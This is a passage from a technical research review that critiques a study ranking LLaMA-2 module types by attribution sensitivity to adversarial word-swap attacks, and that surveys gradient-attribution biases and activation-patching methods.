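| q_proj | 0.0066 | 0.0174 | 0.0092 | 0.0111 | 0.0120 |
| o_proj | 0.0042 | 0.0056 | 0.0102 | 0.0067 | 0.0049 |

The embedding's sensitivity on MNLI is 26 times its sensitivity on QQP. MNLI accounts for 92% of the embedding's average across the three tasks in Base 7B, 88% in Chat 7B, 84% in the mathematics-tuned 7B model and 78% in the programming-tuned one. If the three tasks had similar scores, its share would be about a third. At 13B, its share is 23% in the Chat model and 10% in the Base model.

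MNLI also raises some module types much more than others. In Chat 7B, it supplies 87% of the total for gate_proj and 79% for up_proj, but 64% for down_proj and 58% for k_proj. This puts gate_proj and up_proj near the top of the 7B rankings.

Most of the apparent effect of model size disappears when the MNLI task is left out. The order after the embedding then becomes down_proj, k_proj, q_proj in the Base, Chat and programming-tuned 7B models, the same as in the published rankings for Base and Chat 13B. The mathematics-tuned 7B model is a partial exception, with the order k_proj, down_proj, v_proj, q_proj.

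There's no strong reason to leave MNLI out for good, since it is a third of the evidence and its questions might involve the MLP more, as Asante and colleagues suggest. But if they do, the larger models should show the same pattern, and they don't. On MNLI, Chat 13B has a sensitivity of 0.0055 for k_proj and only 0.0030 for both gate_proj and up_proj. QQP doesn't fit the explanation well either, because it also requires comparing two sentences, yet gate_proj and up_proj rank sixth and seventh on it in Base 7B. Among the Base and Chat models, these two matrices are prominent on only one task at one size.

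A few unusual texts could produce a pattern like this. If the model gave the correct label a very low probability on some MNLI questions, their loss and gradient could be large enough to dominate the average. The published numbers don't show whether this happened, because they include no measure of how much the scores vary between texts.

Ranking the module types within each task and averaging the ranks also stops MNLI from dominating. In Base 7B, the embedding still comes first, with an average rank of 1.3, followed by gate_proj and k_proj, tied at 3.7, and down_proj at 4.0. In the ordinary average, gate_proj is second, while down_proj is second when MNLI is left out. An engineer choosing one module type to protect besides the embedding could therefore get a different answer from each method.

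The rankings are more consistent across tasks in Chat 13B. The embedding ranks first on all three, followed by down_proj, k_proj and q_proj. Some of the gaps are tiny, such as the one on QQP between the sensitivities of down_proj (0.0100) and k_proj (0.0098). In Base 13B, k_proj ranks high largely because of QQP, where its sensitivity is 0.0204. On SST-2, its sensitivity is 0.0060, slightly below those of gate_proj and up_proj.

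### How consistent are the embedding and down_proj?

The embedding comes first on average in every model, but not on every task. Across the eight models and three tasks, it has the highest sensitivity in 19 cases out of 24. The exceptions are:

- Base 7B on QQP, where the embedding has 0.0200 and down_proj has 0.0354
- Base 13B on MNLI, where the embedding has 0.0070 and down_proj has 0.0092
- the mathematics-tuned 7B model on SST-2, where the embedding is only fourth
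- the mathematics-tuned and programming-tuned 13B models on SST-2.

If the eight module types were equally likely to rank first, the embedding would do so in about 3 of 24 cases. Its high sensitivity is the study's best-supported result. Oddly, though, three of the five exceptions are on SST-2, the task that Asante and colleagues associate with the embedding.

The evidence for down_proj is weaker. It ranked in the top four in all eight models, but the models aren't independent. The four 7B models share one set of original weights and the four 13B models share another, so the study may be closer to two observations than eight. If the embedding always came first and the other seven module types fell in random order, there would be an 89% chance that at least one of the seven landed in places two to four in both of two independent rankings. Fine-tuning does change a model, so the real evidence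 is better than that, but it is hard to know by how much.

Despite its averages, down_proj also ranks low in some cases, placing sixth or seventh on SST-2 in three of the four 7B models. It ranks higher in the 13B models, where it is second on all three tasks in Chat 13B and first on MNLI in Base 13B. Overall, down_proj is often among the more sensitive module types, especially at 13B and on QQP.

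The two results also have different implications for compression. The embedding table holds about 2% of the weights in LLaMA-2 7B, so an engineer could leave it uncompressed as a precaution and still keep most of the savings. The down_proj matrices together hold about 21%, so leaving them all uncompressed would give up a large part of the savings. Because the ranking doesn't distinguish these matrices by depth, an engineer can't use it to choose a few of them to leave uncompressed.

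### Sensitivity does not track the loss of accuracy

If a high sensitivity meant that the attack had disrupted the model, then models with more sensitive layers should lose more accuracy. On MNLI, the Chat models do the opposite:

| Model | Embedding sensitivity on MNLI | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Accuracy drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat 7B | 0.7210 | 50.5% | 32.8% | 17.7 |
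| Chat 13B | 0.0094 | 58.1% | 26.7% | 31.4 |
| Base 7B | 0.5232 | 17.1% | 12.4% | 4.7 |
| Base 13B | 0.0070 | 17.9% | 11.1% | 6.8 |

Chat 7B's embedding is 77 times as sensitive as Chat 13B's, but Chat 7B loses just over half as many points.

A negative relationship, in which models with more sensitive layers lose less accuracy, is also plausible. Asante and colleagues observe that Base models have raised and erratic scores on attacked text and often lose less accuracy than Chat models. They suggest that the stronger response may help the model compensate for the attack.

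Neither idea fits all three tasks. Across the eight models, the rank correlation between the embedding's sensitivity and the accuracy drop is −0.57 on SST-2, +0.71 on QQP and −0.40 on MNLI. (A rank correlation is +1 if the two orders match exactly and −1 if they are reversed.) With eight independent models, it would need to reach about ±0.74 to be significant at the usual 5% level. None of the three does, and the evidence is weaker still because these models are related to each other.

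A more basic problem with the idea that Base models compensate for attacks is that Base 7B had hardly any accuracy to lose. It loses only 0.14 points on SST-2, the smallest drop among the uncompressed LLaMA-2 models, but it answers just 0.52% of the clean questions correctly. Guessing between "positive" and "negative" would give about 50%, so the model almost certainly failed to produce a usable label most of the time. On MNLI, which has three possible answers, both Base models score well below the 33% expected from guessing.

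Where a Base model performs well on clean inputs, it is not clearly more robust than the Chat models. On QQP, Base 13B answers 73.8% of clean questions correctly and loses 37.5 points under attack, more than Chat 7B (34.5) or Chat 13B (32.6). On SST-2, it starts at 92.9% and loses 18.8 points, less than Chat 7B (22.1) and much less than Chat 13B (41.6).

Asante and colleagues also report that Chat models have lower attribution scores than Base models on attacked text, for every module type. Their tables list only the absolute difference between clean and attacked scores, so readers can't check this claim or tell whether an attack raised or lowered a score. The differences are smaller in the Chat model for all eight module types at 13B, but larger for seven of the eight at 7B.

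### No direct test of the ranking

Asante and colleagues computed sensitivity scores but did not remove any module or replace its activations to test whether high-sensitivity modules affect robustness more than the others. A module's high sensitivity may therefore be unrelated to whether the attack succeeded.

The study also reports no error bars, which makes the middle of the ranking especially uncertain. In Base 7B, down_proj is third with an average of 0.0294 and up_proj is fourth with 0.0282, a gap of about 4%. The sensitivity of up_proj ranges from 0.0088 to 0.0638 across tasks, so a different sample of questions might easily reverse the two.

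Asante and colleagues also did not use the ranking to guide compression. They compressed LLaMA-2 with three low-rank methods and found that robustness generally improved, but they did not compare sparing the high-sensitivity modules with sparing others. They present the ranking mostly as a suggestion for later work on compression.

The models are also old. Meta (2023) released LLaMA-2 in July 2023, three years before Asante and colleagues published the study in the Findings of the ACL. Meta has since released two more generations, ending with Llama 4 in April 2025. Asante and colleagues tested the accuracy of newer Qwen2.5 models under attack but did not compute attribution scores for them.

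No one appears to have replicated the module ranking on a newer model. The closest study, *Sensitivity, Causality, and Repair Dissociate* (Labiosa, Buff and colleagues, 2026), covers models such as Llama-3 and Qwen2.5, but it compares depths instead of module types, uses typos and similar noise, and measures changes in hidden states without using gradients.

Parts of the ranking might not carry over to Llama-3. In LLaMA-2 7B and 13B, every attention head has its own keys and values. In Llama-3 8B, four query heads share each set of keys and values, so the output of k_proj is a quarter as wide as that of q_proj. Since the size of a score can depend on the width of the output, the high rank of k_proj in the 13B models is a poor guide to its rank in Llama-3.

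A replication would take little compute, because the same few passes through the model supply the scores for every block. Publishing each block's scores, with their spread across texts, would be enough to show whether a few MNLI questions produced the 7B ranking and whether the sensitivity of down_proj comes from a few blocks or from all of them.

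## What else can make a layer's score change under attack?

Attribution sensitivity is the gap between a layer's score on clean text and its score on attacked text. This gap can be large even for a layer that has little to do with the model's failure. Two alternative explanations most undermine a ranking like the one for LLaMA-2. First, a successful attack increases the loss, which inflates every layer's score, though a small change to the calculation corrects this. Second, altered words enter the model at the embedding, so the embedding's score would change even if the attack failed, and no change to the formula can correct that.

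### A larger loss inflates every score

Before it computes probabilities, a classifier gives each label a raw score, called a logit. Let z be the logits, p the probabilities, and y a vector with 1 for the right label and 0 for the others. The loss is

ℓ = log Σ_j exp(z_j) − z_right

The gradient of the first term is p and the gradient of z_right is y, so

∂ℓ/∂z = p − y

To get the gradient at an earlier layer, backpropagation multiplies the vector p − y by a matrix that describes how the logits respond to small changes in that layer. The matrix differs between layers, but p − y is the same for all of them.

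Suppose there are two labels and an attack lowers the probability of the correct label from 0.95 to 0.30. Then p − y goes from (−0.05, +0.05) to (−0.70, +0.70), and all else equal, every layer's score grows fourteenfold. Three modules with clean scores of 0.020, 0.010 and 0.005 would score 0.280, 0.140 and 0.070 under attack. Their sensitivities would be 0.260, 0.130 and 0.065, which are the clean scores multiplied by 13, so the sensitivity ranking matches the clean ranking.

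An attack can't change the logits without changing some activations, so in practice all else is never equal. But a module with a large score on ordinary text is still more likely to show a large change, whatever the attack does to it. Asante and colleagues publish only the differences between scores under attack and scores on ordinary text, so readers can't check how closely their ranking follows the ranking on ordinary text.

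The entry of p − y for the right label can't exceed 1 in size, which limits the inflation, so the factor grows most when the model was confident and right before the attack. LLaMA-2 Base 7B answered almost no SST-2 questions correctly even before the attack, so its factor was probably close to 1 in both runs, and its sensitivities on that task need another explanation. The Chat models went from mostly right to often wrong on SST-2, so they are more exposed to this inflation.

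One remedy is to take the gradient of a logit difference, m = z_right − z_wrong, instead of the loss. The gradient of m with respect to the two logits is always (+1, −1), however confident the model is. With two labels, the gradients of the loss and of m differ only by a factor:

∂ℓ/∂h = −(1 − p_right) · ∂m/∂h

so switching to the logit difference is the same as dividing each loss-based score by 1 − p_right. Nanda, in *Attribution Patching*, recommends logit differences for patching for a further reason: they cancel out the parts of the model that only decide what kind of answer to give. Log probabilities can also mislead, because lowering one dominant logit raises the log probability of every other token, even though nothing has promoted those tokens.

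Another remedy is to divide the attacked score by the clean score. In the example above, all three modules have a ratio of 14, so none stands out. Ratios become erratic when the clean score is close to zero, so averaging over texts before dividing is safer. Either remedy takes a few lines of code. Without one, a ranking by sensitivity mixes the effect of the attack with the size of the clean scores.

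### Normalisation can cancel a score

A model that applies RMSNorm before its output matrix gives the same probabilities if someone doubles the final residual stream. If f is the output and h the stream, then f(ch) = f(h) for every positive number c. Differentiating both sides with respect to c, at c = 1, gives

h · ∇f(h) = 0

Gradient times activation, summed over the whole final residual stream vector, is therefore almost exactly zero on every text, clean or attacked. (It would be exactly zero without the tiny constant that RMSNorm includes to prevent division by zero.) A ranking that included this vector would put it last, even though everything the model has computed passes through it and replacing it with zeros would destroy the prediction.

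For example, if the stream is (3, 4) and the output is its first entry divided by the vector's length, the output is 3/5 = 0.6. The gradient is (0.128, −0.096), so multiplying each entry by its gradient gives +0.384 and −0.384, which sum to zero.

Suppose the embedding supplied (3, 0) and an MLP added (0, 4). The embedding scores +0.384 and the MLP scores −0.384. Each score is nonzero because rescaling only one module's output changes the direction of the total. The MLP's score is fairly accurate, since removing the MLP would raise the output from 0.6 to 1. For the full stream, the norm of the separate products is 0.54 rather than zero, because squaring removes the signs that would make the products cancel.

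The modules' scores still depend on one another. In a LLaMA-style model, multiplying the embedding and the output of every attention and MLP sublayer by the same number rescales the residual stream at every depth, and the normalization layers cancel the rescaling. By the same argument as before, the signed scores of the embedding, all the o_proj outputs and all the down_proj outputs add up to almost exactly zero. In LLaMA-2 7B, the embedding's score must therefore nearly cancel the sum of the other 64. If Asante and colleagues used the dot-product form of their score and averaged over blocks, this constraint could help explain why the embedding came first.

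LayerNorm, an older relative of RMSNorm that also subtracts the mean, causes the same trouble. Ali, Schnake and colleagues (2022), in *XAI for Transformers*, showed that if gradient times activation adds up to R after LayerNorm, then before it the total is only

(1 − Var / (ε + Var)) · R

where Var is the variance of the activations and ε is the constant that prevents division by zero. With a variance of 1 and an ε of 0.00001, about 0.001% of the total survives. They found a milder fault in attention. The attention weights depend on the same inputs that they average, so some heads can get too much credit and others too little.

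Their fix changes only the backward pass, treating the LayerNorm denominator and the attention weights as constants, so the model's output stays the same. To test it, they started from a sentence of blank tokens, restored the words from highest-scoring to lowest, and averaged the probability of the correct label over the steps. On SST-2, this average was 0.847 for ordinary gradient times input, 0.855 with only the attention fix, 0.907 with only the LayerNorm fix and 0.908 with both, so nearly all of the gain came from the LayerNorm fix. They tested only word scores, but layer scores come from the same backward pass.

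Freezing the denominator also introduces an error. In the two-entry example, holding the length at 5 gives the embedding a score of 0.6 and the MLP a score of 0. The embedding's score now equals the effect of removing it, but the MLP's score misses its real effect of 0.4, because the MLP changes the output only by making the vector longer. This kind of error is large in real models. In *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) compared the direct effect of each attention head in GPT-2 Small with an estimate that held the LayerNorm scale fixed. On average, the estimate was off by 49% of the size of a typical effect.

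The same study gives a reason to doubt that normalisation is the main source of error in attribution patching. Baroni and colleagues used fine-tuning to remove LayerNorm from GPT-2 Small, then compared attribution patching with real patching on the residual stream for 480 prompts. If LayerNorm had caused most of the errors, removing it should have shrunk them. The average improvement was −0.026 (standard deviation 0.082 across layers), so removing it did not help. They suspect that the model's other nonlinear parts are responsible.

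That fits with the success of a broader fix. *RelP* (Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) froze the norms and attention weights as Ali and colleagues did, and added rules for the activation functions and gates inside MLPs. On sentences that test whether a model can tell who received an object, the correlation between estimated and real patching effects for MLP outputs in GPT-2 Large rose from 0.006 to 0.956. The gains for attention outputs were smaller. The rules were applied together, so the result doesn't show how much each one contributed.

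The rule for gates matters for LLaMA models, whose MLPs multiply two quantities computed from the same input. The gradient then counts that input twice. In an example from *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (Edin, Christensen and colleagues, 2025), an input of 3 becomes 12 along one path and 15 along the other, and their product is 180. Setting the input to zero removes 180, but gradient times input gives 360. The rule corrects this by halving the gradient at each such product. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) uses this rule together with the frozen norms.

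### Redundant words hide the query and key matrices

Edin and colleagues also identified a bias that affects q_proj and k_proj in particular. These matrices produce the attention scores, which a function called softmax turns into weights. If a_j is the score for token j, s_j is its weight and g_j is the gradient of the output F with respect to that weight, then

∂F/∂a_j = s_j · Σ_k s_k (g_j − g_k)

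The gradient depends on the differences between tokens, so it is zero if all the tokens with sizeable weights supply the same information.

In their example, three tokens have weights of 0.5, 0.5 and 0, and values of 1, 1 and 0, so the output is 1. Removing the attention score of either of the first two tokens moves its weight to the other and leaves the output at 1, so each score looks irrelevant on its own. Removing both moves the weight to the third token, and the output falls to 0.

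An attack can expose this hidden dependence. Suppose a film review contains two equally negative phrases, and an attention head gives each a weight of 0.5. The gradient through the attention scores is zero. The attacker replaces one phrase with wording that the model treats as neutral, so g changes from (1, 1) to (1, 0). The gradient for the first phrase is now 0.5 × 0.5 × 1 = 0.25, even if the attention weights stay the same. The scores of q_proj and k_proj rise, and attribution sensitivity flags both matrices, although the attack only removed a duplicate piece of evidence from the review.

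Edin and colleagues found such redundancy in every input they checked, averaging 65 to 1,200 cases per input, depending on the model and dataset. They flatten the attention weights during the backward pass by computing the softmax at a higher temperature. This brings in tokens with different information, so the gradient no longer vanishes. Their method, GIM, combines this change with frozen norms and halved products. On a benchmark for finding the connections behind a model's behaviour, GIM averaged 2.13, compared with 0.93 for ordinary attribution patching and 0.27 for random choice.

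The softmax correction seems to be the least important of the three. In one test with Llama-3.2 1B on yes-or-no questions, Edin and colleagues removed the highest-scoring words and measured how much the prediction worsened. The full method scored 0.69, compared with 0.68 without the softmax correction, 0.45 without halving and 0.36 without the frozen norms.

Whether the correction is appropriate also depends on what disturbs the attention scores. Compressing q_proj disturbs many scores at once, so the relevant estimate is of their joint effect. An attacker who swaps a single word may disturb only one or two, and the ordinary gradient could then be more accurate. This bias is a good reason to distrust a low rank for q_proj or k_proj, but it doesn't invalidate the rest of a ranking.

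### The attack enters at the embedding

A word swap changes the embedding's output whether or not it fools the model. The embedding's score will therefore usually change after any edit, even one that isn't an attack, such as replacing "film" with "movie".

Activation patching can't distinguish an attack from a harmless edit when it restores the clean embeddings at every altered position. Doing so turns the attacked review back into the original, so the model returns to its original answer whether it is fragile or robust.

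The problem may extend into the first block. Nanda observes that the first MLP in GPT-2 Small seems to act largely as an extension of the embedding, with later blocks using its output instead of the original vectors. A high score for that MLP could therefore also reflect little more than the changed wording of the input.

A researcher can use harmless edits as a control by making another version of each attacked text with the same number of substitutions, chosen at random from suitable synonyms. Jin and colleagues found that random substitutions do much less harm to BERT than a targeted attack. Subtracting the sensitivity under harmless edits from the sensitivity under attack would leave the part specific to the attack.

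Scoring altered and unaltered positions separately also helps. The embedding table ignores context, so an unchanged word has the same vector in both runs. If an attack replaces one token in a 20-token review, any change in the embedding's score at the other 19 positions must come from the gradient. That gradient depends on all the blocks above the embedding, so the change doesn't show that the embedding table itself is responsible.

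Because of this objection, the embedding's first-place ranking is not evidence that the embedding carries robustness. Testing that claim requires altering the embedding table, for example by compressing it, and attacking the model again. The objection weakens comparisons among the seven matrices inside the blocks less, because the edit reaches all of them through the residual stream.

### The attacks had other targets

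The attacks in AdvGLUE++ targeted other models, so some of them cause LLaMA-2 to misclassify the input and others are just awkward rewordings that it classifies correctly. Averaging a layer's score change over both kinds mixes the effect of misclassification with the effect of unusual wording.

If the attacks transfer better to the 13B models than to the 7B models, a difference in their scores could reflect the choice of target instead of the models' size.

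Researchers can partly correct this without new attacks by splitting the texts into those that changed the model's answer and those that didn't. If k_proj is equally sensitive in both groups, its sensitivity doesn't depend on whether the model fails. The comparison should use logit differences, because the loss will be higher in the group where the model was fooled. Attacking each model directly removes the objection entirely, but it takes more computing because an attack such as TextFooler queries the model many times per review.

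### Scores can move while the answer stays the same

Attributions are sometimes so unstable that editing the text rearranges them without changing the prediction. *Estimating the Adversarial Robustness of Attributions in Text with Transformers* (Ivankay, Rigotti and colleagues, 2022) presents an attack that does this deliberately. It finds the words that most influence the attribution map (the scores for all the words in a text). For each of these words, it uses a language model to generate up to 15 substitutes, discards any that change the predicted label, and keeps the one that alters the map most.

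In one case, the attack changed "press the delete key" to "hit the delete key". The classifier's confidence in its label fell only from 0.99 to 0.95, but the correlation between the old and new maps was −0.05, which means they had almost nothing in common. The size of the loss can't explain this, because a correlation ignores the overall scale of the scores. (For a loss-based score, the same small fall in confidence would matter a great deal: 1 − p grows from 0.01 to 0.05, so the scores would grow about fivefold with no change in the predicted label.)

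These results are worst cases, since the attack searched for the most disruptive words. They also concern scores for words rather than layers, and a layer's total could stay fairly steady while individual words swap scores. Still, they show that attribution can change a lot without the model failing.

More recent work suggests that this instability depends partly on how a model was trained. In *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Attribution via Implicit Regularization*, Mehrpanah, Gamba and Azizpour (2026) searched for small changes to an image that change the direction of an image classifier's attribution map as much as possible while nearly preserving the classifier's output. Their measure is about 0 if the map keeps its direction and 2 if it reverses. Attribution maps are unstable where the gradient changes quickly, and the study argues that a high learning rate steers training away from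 such regions.

Raising the learning rate to near the point where training breaks down cut the measure from 0.61 to 0.10 for ResNet-50, a convolutional network, and from 0.11 to 0.07 for ViT-B/16, a transformer. The transformer needed a lower rate for its final layer. Accuracy rose by about six percentage points in both. The original transformer was already much more stable than the original ResNet-50, which is mildly reassuring for language models, but the scores varied widely, with standard deviations of 0.1 and 0.5 respectively.

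The numbers don't transfer directly to layer rankings. Mehrpanah and colleagues scaled every map to the same length, so they measured only changes of direction, while attribution sensitivity measures only changes of size. They also trained their models from scratch on a small set of images. But if learning rates have a similar effect in language models, training settings could account for some of the difference in sensitivity between a LLaMA-2 Base model and its fine-tuned versions.

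The harmless edits used as a control for the embedding can also measure this instability. Scoring several rewordings of each clean text shows how much each module's score varies without an attack. The ranking of two modules is meaningless if their scores differ by less than that variation.

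## How well do gradient scores match what happens when a layer is changed?

A gradient score predicts the effect of changing a layer, such as setting its output to zero or restoring its clean value. Researchers have tested these predictions mostly on single attention heads, by making the change and measuring its effect, and the predictions are often close. The few comparisons for whole layers show much larger errors, and none involved an adversarial attack.

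### Patching in both directions

Activation patching is the standard experiment. Take the film review from earlier, where TextFooler's word swaps changed a classifier's label from negative to positive. To test the MLP in block 12 of a model that makes the same mistake, a researcher would:

1. Run the model on the clean review and save the output of the MLP.
2. Run the model on the attacked review and record the logit difference between "negative" and "positive".
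3. Run the attacked review again, overwrite the MLP's output with the saved clean one, and let the later blocks compute as usual.
4. Compare the new logit difference with those of the two ordinary runs.

The usual summary is the share of the damage that the patch repairs:

recovery = (m_patched − m_attacked) / (m_clean − m_attacked)

Here m is the logit difference. If m is +4 on the clean review, −2 on the attacked one and +1 after patching, the recovery is 3/6, or 0.5, and the label is correct again.

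The patch can also be run in the opposite direction, by copying the MLP's activation from the attacked run into the clean run. This tests necessity, or whether the answer depends on this MLP staying undisturbed, whereas restoring the clean activation tests sufficiency, or whether protecting this MLP alone would be enough to preserve the answer.

Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate the difference between restoring and corrupting a component with an imaginary circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head in the first block copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the second block responds to the two words together. If both words are replaced with random ones, restoring the neuron brings back "Prize", but restoring the head does nothing because "Peace" is still missing. If the original words are kept, corrupting either the head or the neuron stops the circuit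 from producing "Prize".

Restoring the neuron works because its clean value already reflects everything computed before it, as does the clean value of any late layer. High recovery therefore shows that the damage passes through a layer, but the damage may have started much earlier. Restoring the whole residual stream at every position repairs the answer completely no matter which block is chosen, so ranking blocks requires patching only what each block adds to the stream.

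### Choices that change the result

Patching measures effects directly, but the result depends on the setup. In *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, Zhang and Nanda (2023) compared several setups, all of which copied clean activations into a corrupted run.

The effect of restoring a layer depended heavily on how the prompt was corrupted. In one experiment, GPT-2 XL completed prompts such as "The Eiffel Tower is in" after the key information had been removed, either by adding random noise to the embeddings of the landmark's name or by swapping in another landmark. With noise, restoring the MLPs around block 16 had a clear effect, as earlier work had found. With a swapped landmark, this effect almost disappeared. Its peak was two to five times as high with noise, depending on the setup.

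Noise seems to put the model into states that do not occur in training. Zhang and Nanda also used indirect-object identification (IOI), a task in which the model completes sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to". On clean sentences, certain attention heads in GPT-2 Small place 0.58 of their attention on the correct name, Mary. After noise was added, they placed 0.26 on one name and 0.21 on the other. Restoring the heads that normally guide them then recovered only about half of the logit difference, but it recovered all of it when the corruption was a swapped name. Layers that matter for random noise may therefore not matter for fluent word swaps, so a patching study of robustness needs to use the attack it is meant to explain.

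The result also depends on how the output is measured. When Zhang and Nanda restored MLPs at different words of the landmark's name, the last word had 4.33 times the effect of the middle words on the probability of the right answer, but only 1.22 times the effect on the logit difference. Probability can also hide components that hurt the model. If corruption has already lowered the right answer's probability to 0.03, a harmful component can lower it by at most another 0.03. An attacked classifier often gives the right answer a similarly low probability.

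Engineers care about accuracy, but it is a crude measure of a single patch's effect. In the earlier example, a patch that moves the logit difference from −2 to −0.1 repairs nearly a third of the damage without changing the predicted label. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend continuous measures for exploring a model and consider accuracy better suited to confirming a finding.

The logit difference has a weakness too, because it can rise when a patch repairs nothing. An attacked model may be confident in the wrong label, and a patch that merely disrupts it will push the two labels towards equal probability. In the example, this would raise the logit difference from −2 to 0 and give a recovery of 0.33. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) warns that a clean activation may not fit the corrupted context around it, and recommends patching in unrelated activations as a control. If these produce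 as much recovery as the intended ones, the recovery is an artefact.

Patching several layers together can have a larger effect than the sum of their separate effects. For windows of 3, 5 and 10 neighbouring MLPs, Zhang and Nanda found peak effects 1.40, 1.75 and 1.59 times as high as the sums. A layer in the middle of an important window may have little effect by itself, so they advise patching single layers first.

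### When the attack changes the number of tokens

Like attribution patching, real patching works position by position, so it is hard to apply when an attack changes the number of tokens. Zhang and Nanda avoided this problem by only swapping words that kept the number of tokens the same.

*reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying models that score other models' answers, cuts the saved activations to the length of the target text and copies them at the positions both texts share. This works up to the first word that has a different number of tokens in each text. After that, the same position may hold different words in the two texts.

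A researcher could instead match the texts word by word and copy the activation at the last token of each word, or patch only the final position, where the model produces its label. Keeping only pairs of equal length is the simplest option, but it would discard many typo attacks, so the results would apply mainly to word swaps.

### Errors for single attention heads

Attribution patching replaces the real patch with a gradient estimate. Zhang and Wang measured how far the two differ in models with 124 million to 9 billion weights. Most of their tests patch one attention head at a time, after a change of name or of a single token in a short prompt. Their main measure takes the five heads with the largest true effects, averages the errors of the estimates and divides by the range of the true effects:

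| Model and task | Attribution patching | One-step correction | Five-step correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, IOI | 19.78% | 8.42% | 3.54% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, choosing a later year | 19.51% | 7.75% | 6.51% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, factual recall | 53.19% | 50.50% | 48.69% |
| Gemma-2-9B, factual recall | 60.82% | 56.97% | 56.93% |
| Pythia-410M, IOI | 22.34% | 47.48% | 18.03% |

The one-step correction adds the second-order error term, ½ δᵀHδ, to the estimate. For an activation with 4,096 numbers, the matrix H has 16.8 million entries, but the correction doesn't need to compute them. One backward pass gives the gradient, and a second differentiates the product of that gradient and δ to get the vector Hδ. The five-step version divides δ into five equal parts and corrects each one in turn.

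On Llama-3.1-8B, the five-step correction removes 82% of the error on indirect object identification (IOI) but only 8% on factual recall. Using more steps would probably not reduce the factual recall error much, since integrated gradients with ten steps had almost the same error as the five-step correction on that task in three smaller models. A single step can overshoot when the change is large, and on Pythia-410M it more than doubled the error.

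Most of the error comes from how later layers respond to the patch. Zhang and Wang also tried a correction that used only the curvature of the patched neuron's own activation function, and its error exceeded 750%.

Attribution patching can rank heads well even when its estimates of their effects are inaccurate. The Kendall rank correlation between estimated and true effects was 0.35 for Pythia-410M on IOI and 0.72 for Gemma-2-2B on factual recall, even though the top-five error in the Gemma test was 52%. These correlations mean that about 68% of the pairs of heads were in the right order in Pythia and 86% in Gemma. The one-step correction hardly changed the overall order, raising the correlations to 0.352 and 0.734.

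Attribution patching can still rank individual heads far from their true position. In GPT-2 Small, head 11 in block 4 (L4H11), which detects repeated words, has the seventh-largest effect on IOI. Attribution patching estimated that effect as 0.174 instead of 0.765, so it ranked the head 27th. The correction raised the estimate to 0.404 and the rank to 12th. A researcher who used the uncorrected ranking to choose 20 heads to protect would have missed L4H11.

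Zhang and Wang's reliability score, the ratio of the correction to the first estimate, is meant to catch such cases. For this head, it is 0.230/0.174, or 1.32, which is above their suggested threshold of about 0.3. In a test on Pythia-410M, that threshold caught 89% of the estimates that were off by more than half, but it also raised many false alarms: only 36% of the components it flagged had errors that large. The score takes little compute and works as a first filter.

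### Errors for whole layers

A ranking of layers needs estimates for much larger components than heads. Zhang and Wang include a few, and the errors are several times as large. These are median relative errors over all the components and prompts in each test, so they aren't comparable with the top-five errors above:

| Component | Model | Attribution patching | One-step correction |
|---|---|---|---|
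| Attention heads | Pythia-410M | 4.1% | 1.1% |
| Attention heads | Qwen2.5-1.5B | 5.4% | 0.5% |
| Whole MLP output | Qwen2.5-1.5B | 45.6% | 15.7% |
| Residual stream | GPT-2 Small | 42.1% | 14.2% |
| Residual stream | Pythia-410M | 45.4% | 13.6% |

The size of the change probably explains much of this. If δ doubles, the gradient estimate doubles but the second-order error quadruples, so the relative error doubles. Patching a whole layer usually changes the rest of the network far more than patching one of its heads.

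Jafari and colleagues also found a near-zero correlation between estimated and true effects for MLP outputs in GPT-2 Large. RelP, their modified backward pass, beat ordinary attribution patching in eight models with up to 7 billion weights, and it helped most for MLP outputs and the residual stream. It needs no extra passes, which makes it the most promising correction for layer scores. However, they compared it with real patching only on IOI, using 100 pairs of prompts that differ only in the roles of the two names.

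None of this evidence comes from adversarial attacks. The closest test replaces one landmark with another, changing "The Eiffel Tower is located in" to "The Colosseum is located in", which alters several tokens at once. In that test, the one-step correction cut the average error for attention heads by 54% in GPT-2 and 59% in Pythia-410M. Unlike an attack, which is meant to preserve the meaning, a landmark swap is meant to change the answer. Attackers also choose the substitutions that change the output most, and a straight-line estimate might be least reliable for those.

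*AtP* (Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) recommends gradient estimates mainly for small, numerous components and suggests ordinary patching for whole layers. Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model from DeepMind, produces 2.7 billion neuron activations on a 1,024-token prompt, too many to patch one by one. LLaMA-2 7B has only 224 matrices, few enough to patch individually.

### Different tests favour different methods

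Kramár and colleagues wanted to find the most important components with little computation, not to estimate effects exactly. They sorted components by estimated effect and counted how many real patches it took to confirm the top ones. False positives do little harm in this procedure because a real patch exposes them. The main danger is missing important components, and Kramár and colleagues identify two causes.

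Saturated attention is one reason gradient scores can miss the effect of a change. When a head places nearly all its attention on one token, the gradient through its query and key is close to zero, even though replacing the query could move the attention elsewhere. To correct for this, Kramár and colleagues recompute the attention weights exactly and use the gradient only for the computation after them.

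The other cause is cancellation. For example, a component may raise the output by 5 directly and lower it by 4 through later layers, for a true effect of 1. If the gradient overestimates the indirect effect as 5, the estimated total is zero. To fix this, they block the gradient through one layer at a time and average the absolute values of the estimates, which takes an extra backward pass for each layer. They found that these misses depend heavily on the prompt, so they matter less when a study averages over many texts.

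The MIB benchmark (Mueller et al., 2025) evaluates circuits, which are sets of connections between components. It keeps the highest-scoring connections and measures how much of the model's behaviour survives. Zhang and Wang's five-step correction beat both ordinary attribution patching and EAP-IG, a version of integrated gradients for connections, in five of the six settings they report. In the sixth, IOI in Gemma-2-2B, EAP-IG recovered more of the behaviour, scoring 3.29 on the benchmark's scale against 2.15 for the correction.

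Success on circuits doesn't guarantee accurate scores for single components. GIM, Edin and colleagues' method for correcting several gradient biases, is designed for the kind of faithfulness that MIB measures. Zhang and Wang found that it lowered the typical error for heads in Pythia-410M from 4.4% to 2.6%. But for the five most important heads, it did worse than ordinary attribution patching in 12 of 13 tests. It raised the error from 53% to 71% on factual recall in Llama-3.1-8B. A layer ranking compares the effects of individual layers, so a good circuit score is only weak evidence that the ranking is accurate.

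According to Zhang and Wang, a 2026 variance analysis by Méloux and colleagues found that EAP-IG gives unstable results when the prompts or settings vary.

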